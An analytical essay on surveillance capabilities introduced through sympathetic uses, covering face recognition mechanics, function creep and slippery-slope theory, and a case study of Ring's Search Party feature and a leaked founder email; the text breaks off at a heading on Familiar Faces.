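# Surveillance Capabilities Launched Through Sympathetic Uses, and What They Imply for AI Release Decisions

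## How one capability can serve both a lost-dog search and surveillance

In February 2026, Amazon's doorbell-camera company Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a feature that uses a neighborhood's outdoor cameras to look for lost dogs. According to the German broadcaster DW, viewers and experts quickly objected that it could also track people.

Search Party is one of many products that can find, identify or follow someone but are launched for a use few people would oppose. Others alert a homeowner when a parent is at the door, or could identify the people in a room for a blind person. Such a product may never go beyond its first use, or it may acquire new ones, a gradual and contestable change that scholars call function creep. AI developers now face the same possibility of new uses. A general-purpose model that can search the web can also search it for a person, so its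 developer has to decide what to say about that before release and how quickly to widen access.

A capability is what a system can do, whatever its maker sells it for. The stated use is the purpose a company or government gives the public for the system. One capability can have several stated uses. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said in July 2026 that the company was exploring multiple uses of face recognition in its smart glasses, including a tool for visually impaired people. Benign framing means presenting a general capability through one sympathetic stated use. A company may do this whether or not it plans other uses, because either way it has good reason to advertise the use that people like best.

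A bystander is someone a system observes who is not its user and has not agreed to anything. GeekWire's *What Ring's Search Party actually does* explained that Search Party was on by default in eligible cameras and that owners who did not want it had to opt out. People walking past a camera have no setting that lets them do the same.

A dual-use capability serves both beneficial and harmful ends. This describes so many things, including kitchen knives, that knowing a capability is dual-use isn't enough to decide whether to release it. Staged deployment means releasing a capability in steps, to more users or with fewer limits each time. A company might offer face matching to a few hundred testers who are blind, let them store only their own contacts, and lift that limit once it has seen how they use the tool. To outsiders, this can look like function creep, because both start small and grow.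 Outsiders can distinguish the two by checking whether the developer announced the later steps, and the conditions for taking them, in advance.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026) that the advertisement previewed consumer devices that could "identify, track, and locate anything". This claim about what is possible holds better for some parts of the system than for others. GeekWire wrote that when someone reports a lost dog in the app, nearby cameras use AI to scan their saved footage for a likely match. To search for people instead, an engineer would have to replace the model, because one that tells dogs apart will not tell people apart. The cameras, the saved footage and the neighborhood-wide request could stay the same. Even less has to change in a system that recognizes friends' faces, because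 the same model can identify strangers.

### From a photograph to a name

Most face recognition software works in three stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) calls detection, feature extraction and comparison. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains each stage.

The software finds a face in the image, then usually rotates it, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores.

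In feature extraction, a neural network turns those pixels into a faceprint, a string of numbers that represents the face in later comparisons. (The National Academies prefer "template" and advise against "faceprint", because a fingerprint is an image and these numbers are not.) Developers train the network on labeled photographs of many people, from tens of thousands to tens of millions, until it produces similar numbers for two pictures of the same person, despite changes in light, angle and age, and dissimilar numbers for pictures of different people. The training photographs need not include anyone the finished system will recognize, because the network learns how faces differ in general. It therefore works equally well on a user's sister and on a man crossing the street. A faceprint does not make its owner anonymous, because an attacker can, with some difficulty, turn the numbers back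 into something resembling the face.

Software compares two faceprints by measuring how far apart they are, for instance by the angle between them, and gives the result as a similarity score. Every developer uses its own scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 19,000, so the score is not a probability.

Unlocking a phone by face compares the user's face with the owner's stored faceprint. Identifying someone requires one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a gallery of stored faceprints. Each entry is labeled with a name, a place or a web address, and without that label a match would reveal nothing about the person. The software typically scores the new face against every entry and sorts the results.

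The system's owner chooses the similarity threshold, which is the lowest score that counts as a match. A low threshold produces false matches, and a high one misses people who are in the gallery. A test report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, NPL (2025), describes a second setting, the number of top matches to return. Grother, an author of the US government's main test reports on face recognition, distinguishes "lights out" searches, in which the system itself makes the identification, from "investigation" searches, which use no threshold and give a human reviewer a ranked list. Police usually run investigation searches, so the software returns candidates even when the person is not in the gallery.

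None of the three stages depends on whose faces are in the gallery. Ring's Familiar Faces, a separate product from the dog search, lets a camera owner label up to 50 people and then sends alerts such as "Mom at Front Door", according to Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025). Ring says that the face data stays private to the owner's account. Clearview AI sells police and other agencies searches over more than 70 billion public images, according to its company profile in Biometric Update, *Clearview AI*. Even if the two firms share no code, a developer could run the same matching program on either gallery. Ring's cap of 50 is a product decision that would be easy to change.

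Computing power is only a small barrier to moving from lost-dog searches to surveillance. The National Academies report that one highly accurate face recognition algorithm searches 12 million entries in a few tens of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. With some search methods, a gallery 100 times larger may take only about twice as long to search. Labeled pictures of strangers and usable views of their faces are scarcer. Ring gives a recognition range of 9 to 13 feet for its sharper cameras and warns that sunglasses, masks and poor light interfere with recognition.

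Even in its most sympathetic stated use, recognizing friends, a camera must also examine bystanders, because it cannot tell that a visitor is unfamiliar until it has compared the visitor's face with the gallery. When a Ring camera detects a face, it adds the person to the owner's library, named or not, and the system removes unnamed faces after 30 days. Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* says that the camera will notify owners about people it does not recognize.

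### Fifty friends and a hundred million strangers

Gallery size does affect the number of mistakes. Suppose the owner of a hypothetical product sets the threshold so that the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That rate is realistic, since the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses it as the default in its one-to-one tests, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. Now suppose someone who is not in the gallery walks up to the camera.

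If the software falsely matches two different people once in every million comparisons, searching a gallery of 50 friends produces an average of one false match in 20,000 searches. Searching a gallery of 100 million strangers at the same threshold produces an average of 100 false matches per search.

The reasoning follows a standard model in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. If f is the false match rate for one comparison and N the size of the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is

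1 − (1 − f)^N

and this is close to N × f as long as N × f is small. For 50 friends both expressions give 0.00005. For 100 million strangers they part company: the expected number of false matches is 100, while the chance of getting at least one is, for practical purposes, certainty.

A system owner would respond by raising the threshold. To get only one false match in every hundred searches of the large gallery, the false match rate per comparison would have to fall to one in ten billion, which is 10,000 times stricter. The higher threshold would also miss more true matches. That is often acceptable, and the National Academies judge search workable for many purposes even with several hundred million faces, because the best score that any stranger achieves rises only slowly as the gallery grows. They compare this to height: the tallest of 10,000 people is taller than the tallest of 1,000,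 but not by much. Identical twins are an exception, since current algorithms cannot tell them apart. The studies that *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews agree that as a gallery grows, the scores of wrong candidates rise while the scores of true matches barely change, so a strong lookalike becomes more likely.

The simple model has other weak points. NIST cautions that a significant minority of algorithms do not search by separate comparisons, and some of these keep the false alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. False match rates also differ between demographic groups, so a single figure doesn't show which groups are falsely matched more often. And 0.00005 is probably too low for a front door, where visitors include relatives of people in the gallery. In one test that the National Academies describe, researchers put a woman's photograph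 among 12 million others and searched with a picture of her sister, and every algorithm ranked the woman's photograph first.

Clearview's figure of 70 billion also can't simply be used as the number of strangers in the formula, because it counts images, and many may show the same person. When the collection held 30 billion images, Clearview's chief executive said the company had no way to count the individuals in it, according to ID Tech's *Clearview Doesn't Know How Many Individuals Are in Its Database*.

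Better face recognition algorithms reduce the harm to people who are mistaken for someone else, but they also make it easier for a stalker to find the right person. With cooperative, well-lit photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 already found the right entry in 99.9 percent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people.

### Location records and web searches

Location tracking is general in the same way. A phone or tag gets its position from satellite signals or from nearby phones and Wi-Fi networks whose positions are already known, and a service stores an identifier, a place and a time. Someone who has lost their keys can look up the latest position of the tag attached to them, and a stalker can run the same search after hiding a tag in someone's bag. The same sensors and database can also be used to find every device that was at a clinic or a protest at a given hour. Even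 without names, the resulting list can reveal who was there, because the address where a phone spends most nights nearly identifies its owner.

Agentic search, in which an AI model searches the web over many steps and combines what it finds, needs even less adjustment. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model writes a query, reads the results, picks out a detail such as a town or an employer, and uses it in the next query. The same process can be used to reunite school friends or to attempt deanonymization, which means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous account to a real person. For deanonymization, the model collects the places, dates and hobbies that the account mentions and looks for the one person who fits them all. Nobody has to assemble a gallery first because the model searches public web pages, and the user can switch to a new target by writing one sentence. A developer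 can train the model to refuse some requests or can watch for suspicious patterns of use, but a request to find a former partner who has fled may have exactly the same wording as a request to find an old friend.

### Three readings of a case

When a sympathetic use relies on a general capability, the same capability could also serve wider uses. That doesn't establish what the company intended or what happened afterwards. The company may have planned the sympathetic use as a first step, it may have launched the product in good faith and expanded its use later, or the use may never have widened.

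Showing that a company planned a sympathetic use as a first step toward a broader one requires evidence from before the launch, such as a memo or roadmap in which decision-makers treat it that way. An enthusiastic remark by one employee is not enough, and neither is a broader use that appears later, because products launched without such a plan also acquire broader uses.

The case that a company launched a product honestly and widened its use later depends on early documents that describe only the stated use and on a traceable later change, such as a new class of customer or revised terms of service. Outsiders seldom see the early documents, so their failure to find a plan for wider use is only weak evidence that none existed. Quite a few cases will therefore remain undecided between a later change and a plan from the start. The effect on bystanders may be the same either way, but the difference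 matters when judging the company.

It is hardest to show that a use never widened, because this takes years of records with no sign of wider use, preferably access logs or outside audits. A six-month-old product has hardly had time to change. It also matters why the use stayed narrow, since a law or a technical limit may keep it narrow for longer than a lack of customers would. Uses that stay narrow get little news coverage, so anyone who counts only the famous examples will overestimate how often uses widen.

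WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* describes unreleased software in Meta's phone app that would compare faces with a gallery that was stored on the phone and that Meta could update. The code showed that Meta had built much of the system, but reporters could not establish whether the gallery would hold the faces of friends or strangers. WIRED found that Meta removed the components one day after the report.

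Several kinds of evidence bear on such cases, and each shows something different. Theories of function creep describe how one accepted use could lead to another, but not how often it does. Leaked documents come closest to showing intent, although the leaker chooses which ones the public sees. Code inspection shows what a developer has built, whether or not it ever ran. The long-run record of older location and camera systems is the best source on actual effects, because it shows who ended up searching for whom. Surveys measure how much the wording of a purpose changes what people say they would accept. Tests of AI models show only what a model can do under test conditions. Launch documents show what a developer chose to disclose, and readers can check them against the independent tests. The most important are system cards, in which AI labs report a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

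## Theories of how one accepted use leads to others

Scholars used the term function creep for years without defining it clearly. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications used the term every year, but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

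A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does. Adding face recognition to a doorbell camera so that it names visitors is transformative, but fitting a wider lens is not. If the naming arrives as one more small update, people may not notice that the camera now does a different kind of thing. The change is contestable because they could reasonably object to it if they noticed.

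Companies would call many such expansions innovation. According to Koops, people speak of creep when nobody has properly acknowledged the change as transformative, so the discussion it called for has not taken place. The same new use can therefore be innovation at one company and creep at another. For example, if a company wants its cameras to start identifying people, the change is innovation, for better or worse, if the company announces it and lets customers and regulators argue about it before making it, but creep if the company just mentions it in the release notes. Showing function creep therefore requires evidence of what the owner told people as well as what the system does.

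The word "proper" is a problem because somebody has to decide what a system is properly for. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so new uses are part of their normal operation, and that dominant interests decide which purpose counts as correct. Face matching fits this account, since the same program runs on any gallery. But if every new use is normal, the term no longer helps to distinguish troubling uses from harmless ones. Koops's version is easier to apply to a real case, because a researcher can compare what a system does with its owner's earlier announcements.

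### Three votes on street cameras

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains in detail how one decision can lead to another. He defines a slippery slope as any case in which a decision A, which a person may find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will later choose B, which that person opposes. The slide can be sudden, and it can happen even when a clear line separates A from B, because other voters, judges and legislators may not draw the line there.

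Volokh's main example is a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps. Under plan A, the police record over the tapes every day and use no face recognition. Under plan B, they keep the tapes and add face recognition. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want A but not B, and 60 percent prefer B but would settle for A. Among the 80 percent who want cameras, three in ten think they cost too much and will vote no until the money has been spent. A proposal needs 55 percent to pass.

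| Proposal | Votes in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From no cameras straight to B | 42% | Fails |
| From no cameras to A | 56% | Passes |
| From A to B, with the cameras already paid for | 60% | Passes |

Plan A passed only because 14 percent of voters wanted A, and nothing more, at the going price. They ended up with the outcome they liked least, even though nobody had changed their mind about surveillance. The 18 percent who had always liked B but had opposed the cameras as too expensive decided the last ballot.

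Volokh's example is hypothetical, and its outcome depends on the numbers. With his other figures unchanged, voters move from A to B only if between about 8 and 31 percent of the people who want cameras object to the cost. Voters would adopt B at once if there were fewer objectors, and would reject even A if there were more.

In what Volokh calls a cost-lowering slope, the first step can make the second cheaper by supplying tools (such as cameras), information, experience or legal powers. If one use usually leads to others this way, the later uses should rely mostly on equipment and data that somebody has already paid for.

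General-purpose AI may further lower the cost of adding new uses. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that the expense of building narrow AI tools once limited what organizations could deploy, whereas users can ask a general-purpose model to attempt any task they can describe. On that view, a police force that already stores video might not need to commission a new product for each new kind of search.

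### Attitudes, attention and political power

A first step can also change what people think is right. Few voters have time to study every policy, so many treat the existence of a law as evidence that the law is sound. Volokh gives the example of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Some people will conclude that the government may photograph drivers who are breaking traffic laws, while others will conclude that it may record anything people do in public. Years later, the cameras are still there but most people have forgotten the original argument for them, so a supporter of citywide cameras can cite them as a precedent for the broader principle. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated questions, among people who have no firm view, and where the public trusts the legal system, but acknowledges that these are conjectures.

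How moderate an option seems can also depend on the alternatives. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants judged a mid-level photographic camera a better deal than a low-end one. When researchers added a high-end model, participants favored the mid-level camera over the low-end one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a doorbell that identifies a few friends may seem moderate once someone sells glasses that identify everyone.

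People can also misjudge how well the first step worked, especially if its benefits are easier to see than its harms. A family that gets its dog back knows the cameras helped, but a passer-by may never find out that the same cameras recorded them.

Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, apply a similar idea to small intrusions, which they trace to the spread of cameras and biometric sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches. They argue that privacy law relies on social norms to decide what counts as a violation, but people get used to being observed, so a law that ignores minor intrusions helps to make surveillance normal. *Normalizing Surveillance* cites findings from moral psychology to support the claim that widespread surveillance typically makes people view it more favorably. But people may also grow more relaxed about a camera because they have learned that it does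 less harm than they feared. A survey that finds higher acceptance after a launch cannot distinguish habituation from this kind of learning unless it includes questions about what people have learned.

Small changes can pass even when attitudes stay the same, because they attract little attention. Volokh's example is a ban on one rare type of rifle. Most voters don't own one, don't know anyone who does and would rather think about something else. Journalists are less keen to cover the sixth or seventh step in a series than the first, and opponents who fight every minor change risk looking like extremists. A public that would have refused one large change may therefore accept it as a series of small ones. Volokh concedes that people may instead resent a string of small changes more than they would have resented one large one. For a product, the obvious small step is a software update. If inattention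 is what lets uses widen, a company that reveals all its planned uses at once should meet more protest than one that adds the same uses through successive updates.

Finally, the first step can change who has political power. In Volokh's example, legalizing marijuana sales but banning advertising creates an industry with the money and the motive to lobby for the right to advertise. The size of a group can matter as much as its money. Suppose half of all voters own guns and 80 percent of the owners oppose a handgun ban, while 75 percent of the non-owners support one. The ban loses, 47.5 to 52.5. Now suppose a costly safety course discourages new buyers until only 40 percent of voters own guns. The ban wins, 53 to 47, although opinion within each group has not changed. For street cameras, the new interest group might consist of the vendors who maintain them, the detectives who rely on the footage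 and the residents who feel safer, all of whom might support the next proposal. A victory can also make a movement look stronger than it is, and legislators who want to be on the winning side may then vote for its next bill.

Volokh wrote about laws, and his mechanisms apply unevenly to products. A company can add a feature without a majority vote, as long as its managers expect the revenue to exceed the remaining cost, so lower costs should matter even more in a company than in a legislature. Public attitudes matter mainly because lost customers or new regulation can stop the company. Bystanders have less influence than voters or customers because they have no subscription to cancel.

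### More surveillance for the same purpose

In *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks*, the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi (2022) concluded from Swedish legislative documents going back to 1945 that surveillance can grow even if its purpose stays fixed. In function creep, the authorities apply a power to more people or more kinds of activity.

Altered affordances are changes in what a technology makes possible while the rule governing it stays the same. Over the years, Swedish lawmakers repeatedly described call records as much less sensitive than the content of calls, using almost the same words to explain why. During that time, the records changed from lists of numbers dialed on a landline to the minute-by-minute location of a mobile phone.

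In a safeguard rollback, the purpose also stays the same but the protections weaken, often because officials say the protections stop the power from working. The Swedish Security Service once needed particular reasons to assume that someone would commit certain serious crimes before it could put them under preventive surveillance. An evaluation found this standard hard to meet in practice, and in 2015 Sweden replaced it with a test of "significant risk".

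Consumer products can also become more powerful or lose safeguards. If an update lets a doorbell recognize faces from twice as far away, the owner has a more powerful device under the same terms of service. If the manufacturer keeps the faces of unnamed visitors for a year instead of a month, it has weakened a safeguard. A reviewer who compared only the stated uses before and after would miss both changes.

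The Swedish history also gives some support to the idea that an early step serves as a precedent. A 1973 law allowed preventive wiretaps on suspected members of terrorist organizations whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In 2007 the government pointed to that law when it argued that much wider powers were nothing new. But two official inquiries in the late 1980s had rejected wider powers, one of them after the murder of prime minister Olof Palme, and Sweden abandoned the limit only after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and those in Madrid and London. The old law made the new one easier to defend, but one country's history can't establish whether Sweden would have passed the new one anyway after such attacks.

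### Foresight and the norms of a setting

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why it is hard to look ahead before taking early steps, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and other systems depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct later.

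Identification technology fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Anyone who understands how face matching works can foresee that a gallery of strangers could replace a gallery of friends. It is hard to foresee who will ask for the change, when, and whether the company will agree. Volokh's mechanisms help explain why late correction is so difficult, since by then the equipment is paid for, the public is used to it, and a group profits from it.

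*Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, a paper on the part of the US Constitution that limits searches, describes courts that put off ruling on new surveillance practices until social norms become clear. By waiting for this information, the courts give up power over how the norms form.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can explain what is wrong with a new use of data even when the data is unchanged. The theory, which she set out in a 2004 article and developed in *Privacy in Context* (2010), holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Each flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject, a type of information and a condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality, sale or a court order. A change in any of these can break the norm. When a doorbell shows its owner a clip of a visitor, it works much like a peephole.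 If the company passes the same clip to the police, only the recipient and the condition have changed, but that may be enough to break the norm. The theory also applies in public places. People on a sidewalk expect others to see them and then forget them, and a searchable archive violates their expectation of being forgotten.

But norms change, and if people get used to small intrusions, as Hartzog and colleagues fear, a test based on current expectations will gradually come to allow what it once ruled out. Nissenbaum responds by treating a broken norm as a warning, then asking whether the old or the new flow of information better serves the purposes of the setting and wider values such as fairness and freedom. This leaves room for useful changes, such as glasses that identify which colleagues are in the room for a blind person, who learns only what sighted people there already know. This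 approach works less well on a street, because people disagree about what a street is for.

### Objections and replies

Almost any tool could lead to something bad, so a person who refused every risky first step would have to refuse most useful inventions. Volokh accepts this point and adds that fear of a later step B can do damage too, because voters may reject a good proposal A that most of them would have liked on its own. The philosopher Wibren van der Burg, whom Volokh quotes, describes a more confident view that a democratic society that can stop now will be able to stop later. Volokh replies that different people, or at least a different majority, will be deciding later.

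A better reply to the objection is to compare magnitudes. Let b be the benefit of A and h the harm of B. Let p₁ be the probability of B if A goes ahead, and p₀ the probability of B if it doesn't. The slope is then a sufficient reason to reject A only if

(p₁ − p₀) × h > b

The difference between the probabilities matters most. If a rival will sell the wider use anyway, p₀ is already high and giving up A achieves little. Volokh notes that rejecting A can even make B more likely if it enrages a public that wants something done. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise argues that a slope claim is about one step making the next more likely, though not necessarily highly likely or inevitable. Anyone who uses the argument should therefore name a mechanism and indicate how strong it is.

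Some scholars think face recognition meets this test. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even seemingly benign uses can start to normalize the technology, and that a ban is the only appropriate response. If the harm is large enough, a small rise in its probability would justify a ban. But theory alone can't show that the probability rises, and a ban would take the tool away from blind users.

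Another objection is that people may adopt the later use openly, and be right to. In the street-camera example, 60 percent of voters favored face recognition from the beginning, so the last vote gave the majority what it wanted. Kornweitz describes a beneficial repurposing in which researchers used an algorithm that scores patients' health risks to look for racial bias, and found that it rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients. Koops's definition already allows for such cases, since it doesn't count a change as function creep if people recognize and debate it.

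An open decision can still be unfair to people who had no part in it. The customers who choose to buy a new feature are different people from those who walk past the camera, and some of the footage may date from when the company promised to use it for something else. The debate also comes late, when voters have already paid for cameras with face recognition and only 40 percent of them would vote to take the cameras down.

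The most practical objection is that designers can build in a stopping point. Volokh suggests that a government could buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition, or that a constitutional right could rule out plan B. Moderates could then vote for plan A without worrying that it would lead to plan B, so a firm limit would help a useful tool get approved. Kornweitz, however, argues that the belief in control by design is what enables function creep. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), on a national identity system for AI agents in China, similarly concludes that if the law comes to allow tracing for minor offenses as well as serious crimes, no technical protocol can prevent it. The paper therefore turns to institutions that would make creep detectable and reversible.

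These replies apply to some limits more than others. Ring can raise its cap of 50 named faces with a software update, but it can't search footage that it never recorded or has truly deleted. A limit is stronger if removing it takes new hardware, or the consent of a court or legislature, because that restores some of the expense or effort that the first step removed. The rollbacks Naarttijärvi describes are a reason to keep checking even these stronger limits, since a safeguard that really constrains its owner also gives the owner a reason to complain about it.

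### Predictions

If these theories describe real systems well, the evidence should show most of the following:

- Wider uses appear more often where the narrow use came first than in comparable places or products without it. If they don't, the first step made no difference.
- The wider uses run mainly on devices, footage or records that the first use had already paid for.
- People who have lived with the narrow use accept the wider one more readily than similar people who haven't, especially if they had no firm opinion before.
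- A series of small expansions draws less press coverage and protest than a single announcement of the same total change.
- Vendors, agencies and users who gained from the first use are prominent among those asking for the next.
- Owners loosen the limits they can change alone sooner than limits that require new hardware or somebody else's permission.
- Some systems come to reveal much more about people while their stated use and their terms stay the same.

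## Ring's lost-dog search: public statements and a leaked email

Ring launched Search Party in autumn 2025, so it is too new to test most of these predictions. But outsiders can compare what the company told the public about a sympathetic use with what its founder told staff.

### How a search works

A Ring camera's owner gets an alert when the camera's saved footage contains a likely match for a dog that someone nearby has reported missing, according to Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party*. The alert includes a picture of the dog and the footage, and the camera's owner can ignore it, call the neighbor or share the clip. Ring's *Be a hero in your neighborhood* explains that a shared clip appears as a comment on the original post, and that a search covers only the area around the pet owner's home. The search ends after a few hours unless the pet owner renews it.

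A camera takes part only if its owner stores video with Ring. Popular Science's *How the Ring Search Party feature works* stresses that nobody accesses the live feed.

Search Party is on by default, and Consumer Reports notes that it scans footage from every available camera in the neighborhood without asking permission each time. An owner who has never opened the settings therefore takes part in every nearby search, although neighbors see a clip only if the owner chooses to share it. In a letter to Ring, the Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026) counted six steps to turn the feature off. T3's *New Ring cameras get Search Party feature that can find lost dogs* reported that the default annoyed many users from the start.

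By February 2026 Search Party also covered wildfires. When a fire is nearby, cameras look for flames and smoke, and owners can send snapshots to Watch Duty, a nonprofit that monitors fires and may put the pictures on a public map. Owners have to switch on sharing separately for each fire, and it stops after 24 hours unless they extend it.

Amazon says Search Party has helped reunite more than one lost dog a day with its owner since the launch. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* attributes a more exact figure, 99 dogs in 90 days, to Amazon's chief executive. Both figures come from Amazon, which sells the cameras, and neither shows how many of the dogs would have come home anyway. Julie Castle, who runs an animal charity that partners with Ring, told AARP that around 70 percent of lost dogs stay within a few blocks of home. That makes a neighborhood camera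 search sensible, but it also makes it easier for owners to find their dogs by walking around and calling them.

Some individual stories are more persuasive. Amazon describes a woman in Wichita, Kansas, whose dog Nyx dug out under a fence. A neighbor's video was her only lead, and she found him within 15 minutes. But Amazon also says people made more than a million reports of lost or found pets in the app in a single year, so one reunion a day is small compared with the demand.

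### From the launch to the leak

Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, presented Search Party at Amazon's annual devices event in New York, which *Lost Dog?* (Smith, 2025) covered on October 1. In early October, soon after the launch, Siminoff sent all Ring employees the email that later leaked. That month, Ring and Flock Safety, a company that operates license-plate readers for police, announced that they would work together. Ring added Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature, in December.

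The 30-second Super Bowl advertisement ran on February 8, 2026, and showed cameras across a neighborhood tracking a lost dog. Viewers called it sinister on social media, and many said they would turn Search Party off, according to *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. On February 12, Ring and Flock called off their project. On February 18, the news site 404 Media published the email in *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand ‘Search Party’ Surveillance Beyond Dogs*.

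By the time of the protest, Search Party had been on by default for about four months. 404 Media reported that it got "some attention" at launch and an extreme backlash only after the advertisement. This fits Volokh's point that small changes can pass because few people notice them. Search Party launched in October as one app feature among many new products, then reached a Super Bowl audience in February. The public mood may also have changed. The Associated Press mentions the outcry that Flock was already facing during the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, which gave people who had followed it a new reason to distrust networks of cameras.

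### The cancelled Flock integration

Ring ended its partnership with Flock but kept Search Party, its dog search. News coverage could easily give the impression that Ring dropped the search because viewers protested. DW named the commercial as the trigger for the end of the partnership. The CBS News headline, *Amazon ends Flock partnership after backlash over Super Bowl ad*, also places the partnership's end after the backlash, though the article explains that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock.

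Police use Ring's Community Requests feature to ask camera owners for footage from an area they are investigating, and owners can refuse. A planned integration with Flock would have let owners also answer requests that came through Flock. In *Ring and Flock Cancel Partnership*, Ring (2026) wrote that the integration never launched and that Flock never received any customer videos, which Flock confirmed.

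Ring said it cancelled the project because the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated", and didn't mention the advertisement. The protest plausibly played a part, since the announcement came four days after the Super Bowl, and a company under attack has an obvious motive not to admit that. The stated reason may also be true, and a project that looked more demanding than expected would have been easy to drop that week. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it rules out publication of the email as a cause, because 404 Media's story appeared six days after the cancellation.

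The cancellation changed little in practice for Ring owners. Community Requests continued, and Ring defended it in the same announcement. The company wrote that after a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbors sent police 168 videos, one of which identified a new witness and helped solve the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the suspicion also extended to Flock's license-plate readers, which some cities dropped.

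Search Party, the feature viewers had objected to, kept expanding. Anyone in the United States can now start a search, with or without a Ring camera. In September 2026 Ring said it would bring the feature to Britain in October, according to *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026). AARP reports that a search for cats is on the product road map. The feature's use has widened to fires, more users and a second country, and none of these changes involves looking for a person. They aren't function creep by Koops's definition, because Ring announced each one publicly and people could argue about it.

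### What Siminoff wrote, and Ring's reply

Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* quotes the email's central passage. Siminoff wrote that "the foundation we created with Search Party, first for finding dogs", would become one of the most important pieces of technology for Ring's mission. He said staff could now see a future in which Ring could "zero out crime in neighborhoods", but that much work remained. heise online's *Reduce crime to zero* reports that Ring confirmed the email is authentic.

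404 Media summarized this as a statement that Search Party, or features like it, "would be expanded" to eliminate crime. Eight days later, Krishnamoorthi repeated the summary in a letter to Ring as something Siminoff had reportedly told employees. The quoted sentences are vaguer. They express a belief about how important the technology will be and a hope about crime, but don't name a product, a date or a budget, or mention searching for people.

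"First for finding dogs" is also hard to read as completely innocent. It could just mean that cats and wildfires come next, as they did or soon may, but neither has anything to do with crime. Cameras can reduce crime only by helping somebody deter, find or identify people. That wouldn't necessarily take face recognition. Quicker answers to police requests might serve the same goal, and Siminoff had suggested in an earlier email that Community Requests could have helped to catch the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk.

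Ring gave its fullest reply in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*. A spokesperson said that Siminoff had been speaking broadly about the long-term potential of "customer-controlled features and technologies working together", and that no single feature is designed to eliminate crime. The company said Search Party uses detection technology built specifically for dogs and "does not process human biometrics or track people". It added that the decision to share a clip "remains firmly in the customer's hands". Siminoff had made a similar case to CBS News a few days earlier, calling the feature an intelligent assistant that lets people be good neighbors.

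Ring's reply is strong as a description of the present feature. A model that tells dogs apart can't pick out a person, and a camera owner who ignores an alert shares nothing with the neighbors. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried mainly that Ring could one day combine neighborhood searches with the face recognition it already sells. The reply doesn't address that, and Engadget noted that it contained no information about what the company would build in future. Android Authority's *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026) said that Ring almost certainly had no plans for mass surveillance any time soon, but would be unlikely to announce them if it did. The second claim is hard to use as evidence, because any denial would be consistent with it.

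The email is good evidence that by early October 2025 Ring's leader saw the dog search as a foundation for work against crime. Because he could act on what he wrote, it is stronger evidence of intent than an engineer's enthusiastic remark would be. He also wrote it four months before the protest, when he had no critics to answer.

The email is weaker evidence of why Ring built the feature, because Siminoff sent it after the launch. The gap was short, and the idea may well have been older, but he could also have seen the larger possibilities only once the dog search existed. Messages to staff after a big launch also tend to be grand. Ring's spokesperson said that Siminoff writes these emails "knowing they may be shared externally". If so, the email is a less reliable guide to private plans than a confidential memo would be.

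Ring's ambition to reduce crime was public. When Amazon bought the company in 2018, Siminoff said that reducing crime in neighborhoods had been at the core of everything Ring did. Amazon's page about Search Party also presents the wider release as progress toward safer neighborhoods, for pets as well as people. The leak's new information was that Siminoff, who runs Ring, had directly connected the dog search to an end to crime.

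The email therefore makes it more likely that Ring saw Search Party as a first step, but it doesn't establish that the company planned to search for people. Product road maps, design documents or budgets could show whether it did. Krishnamoorthi asked for such records, specifically documents and communications about using Search Party or other doorbell features to identify individuals. He set a deadline of March 12, 2026, but his letter was a request, not a subpoena.

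### Familiar Faces

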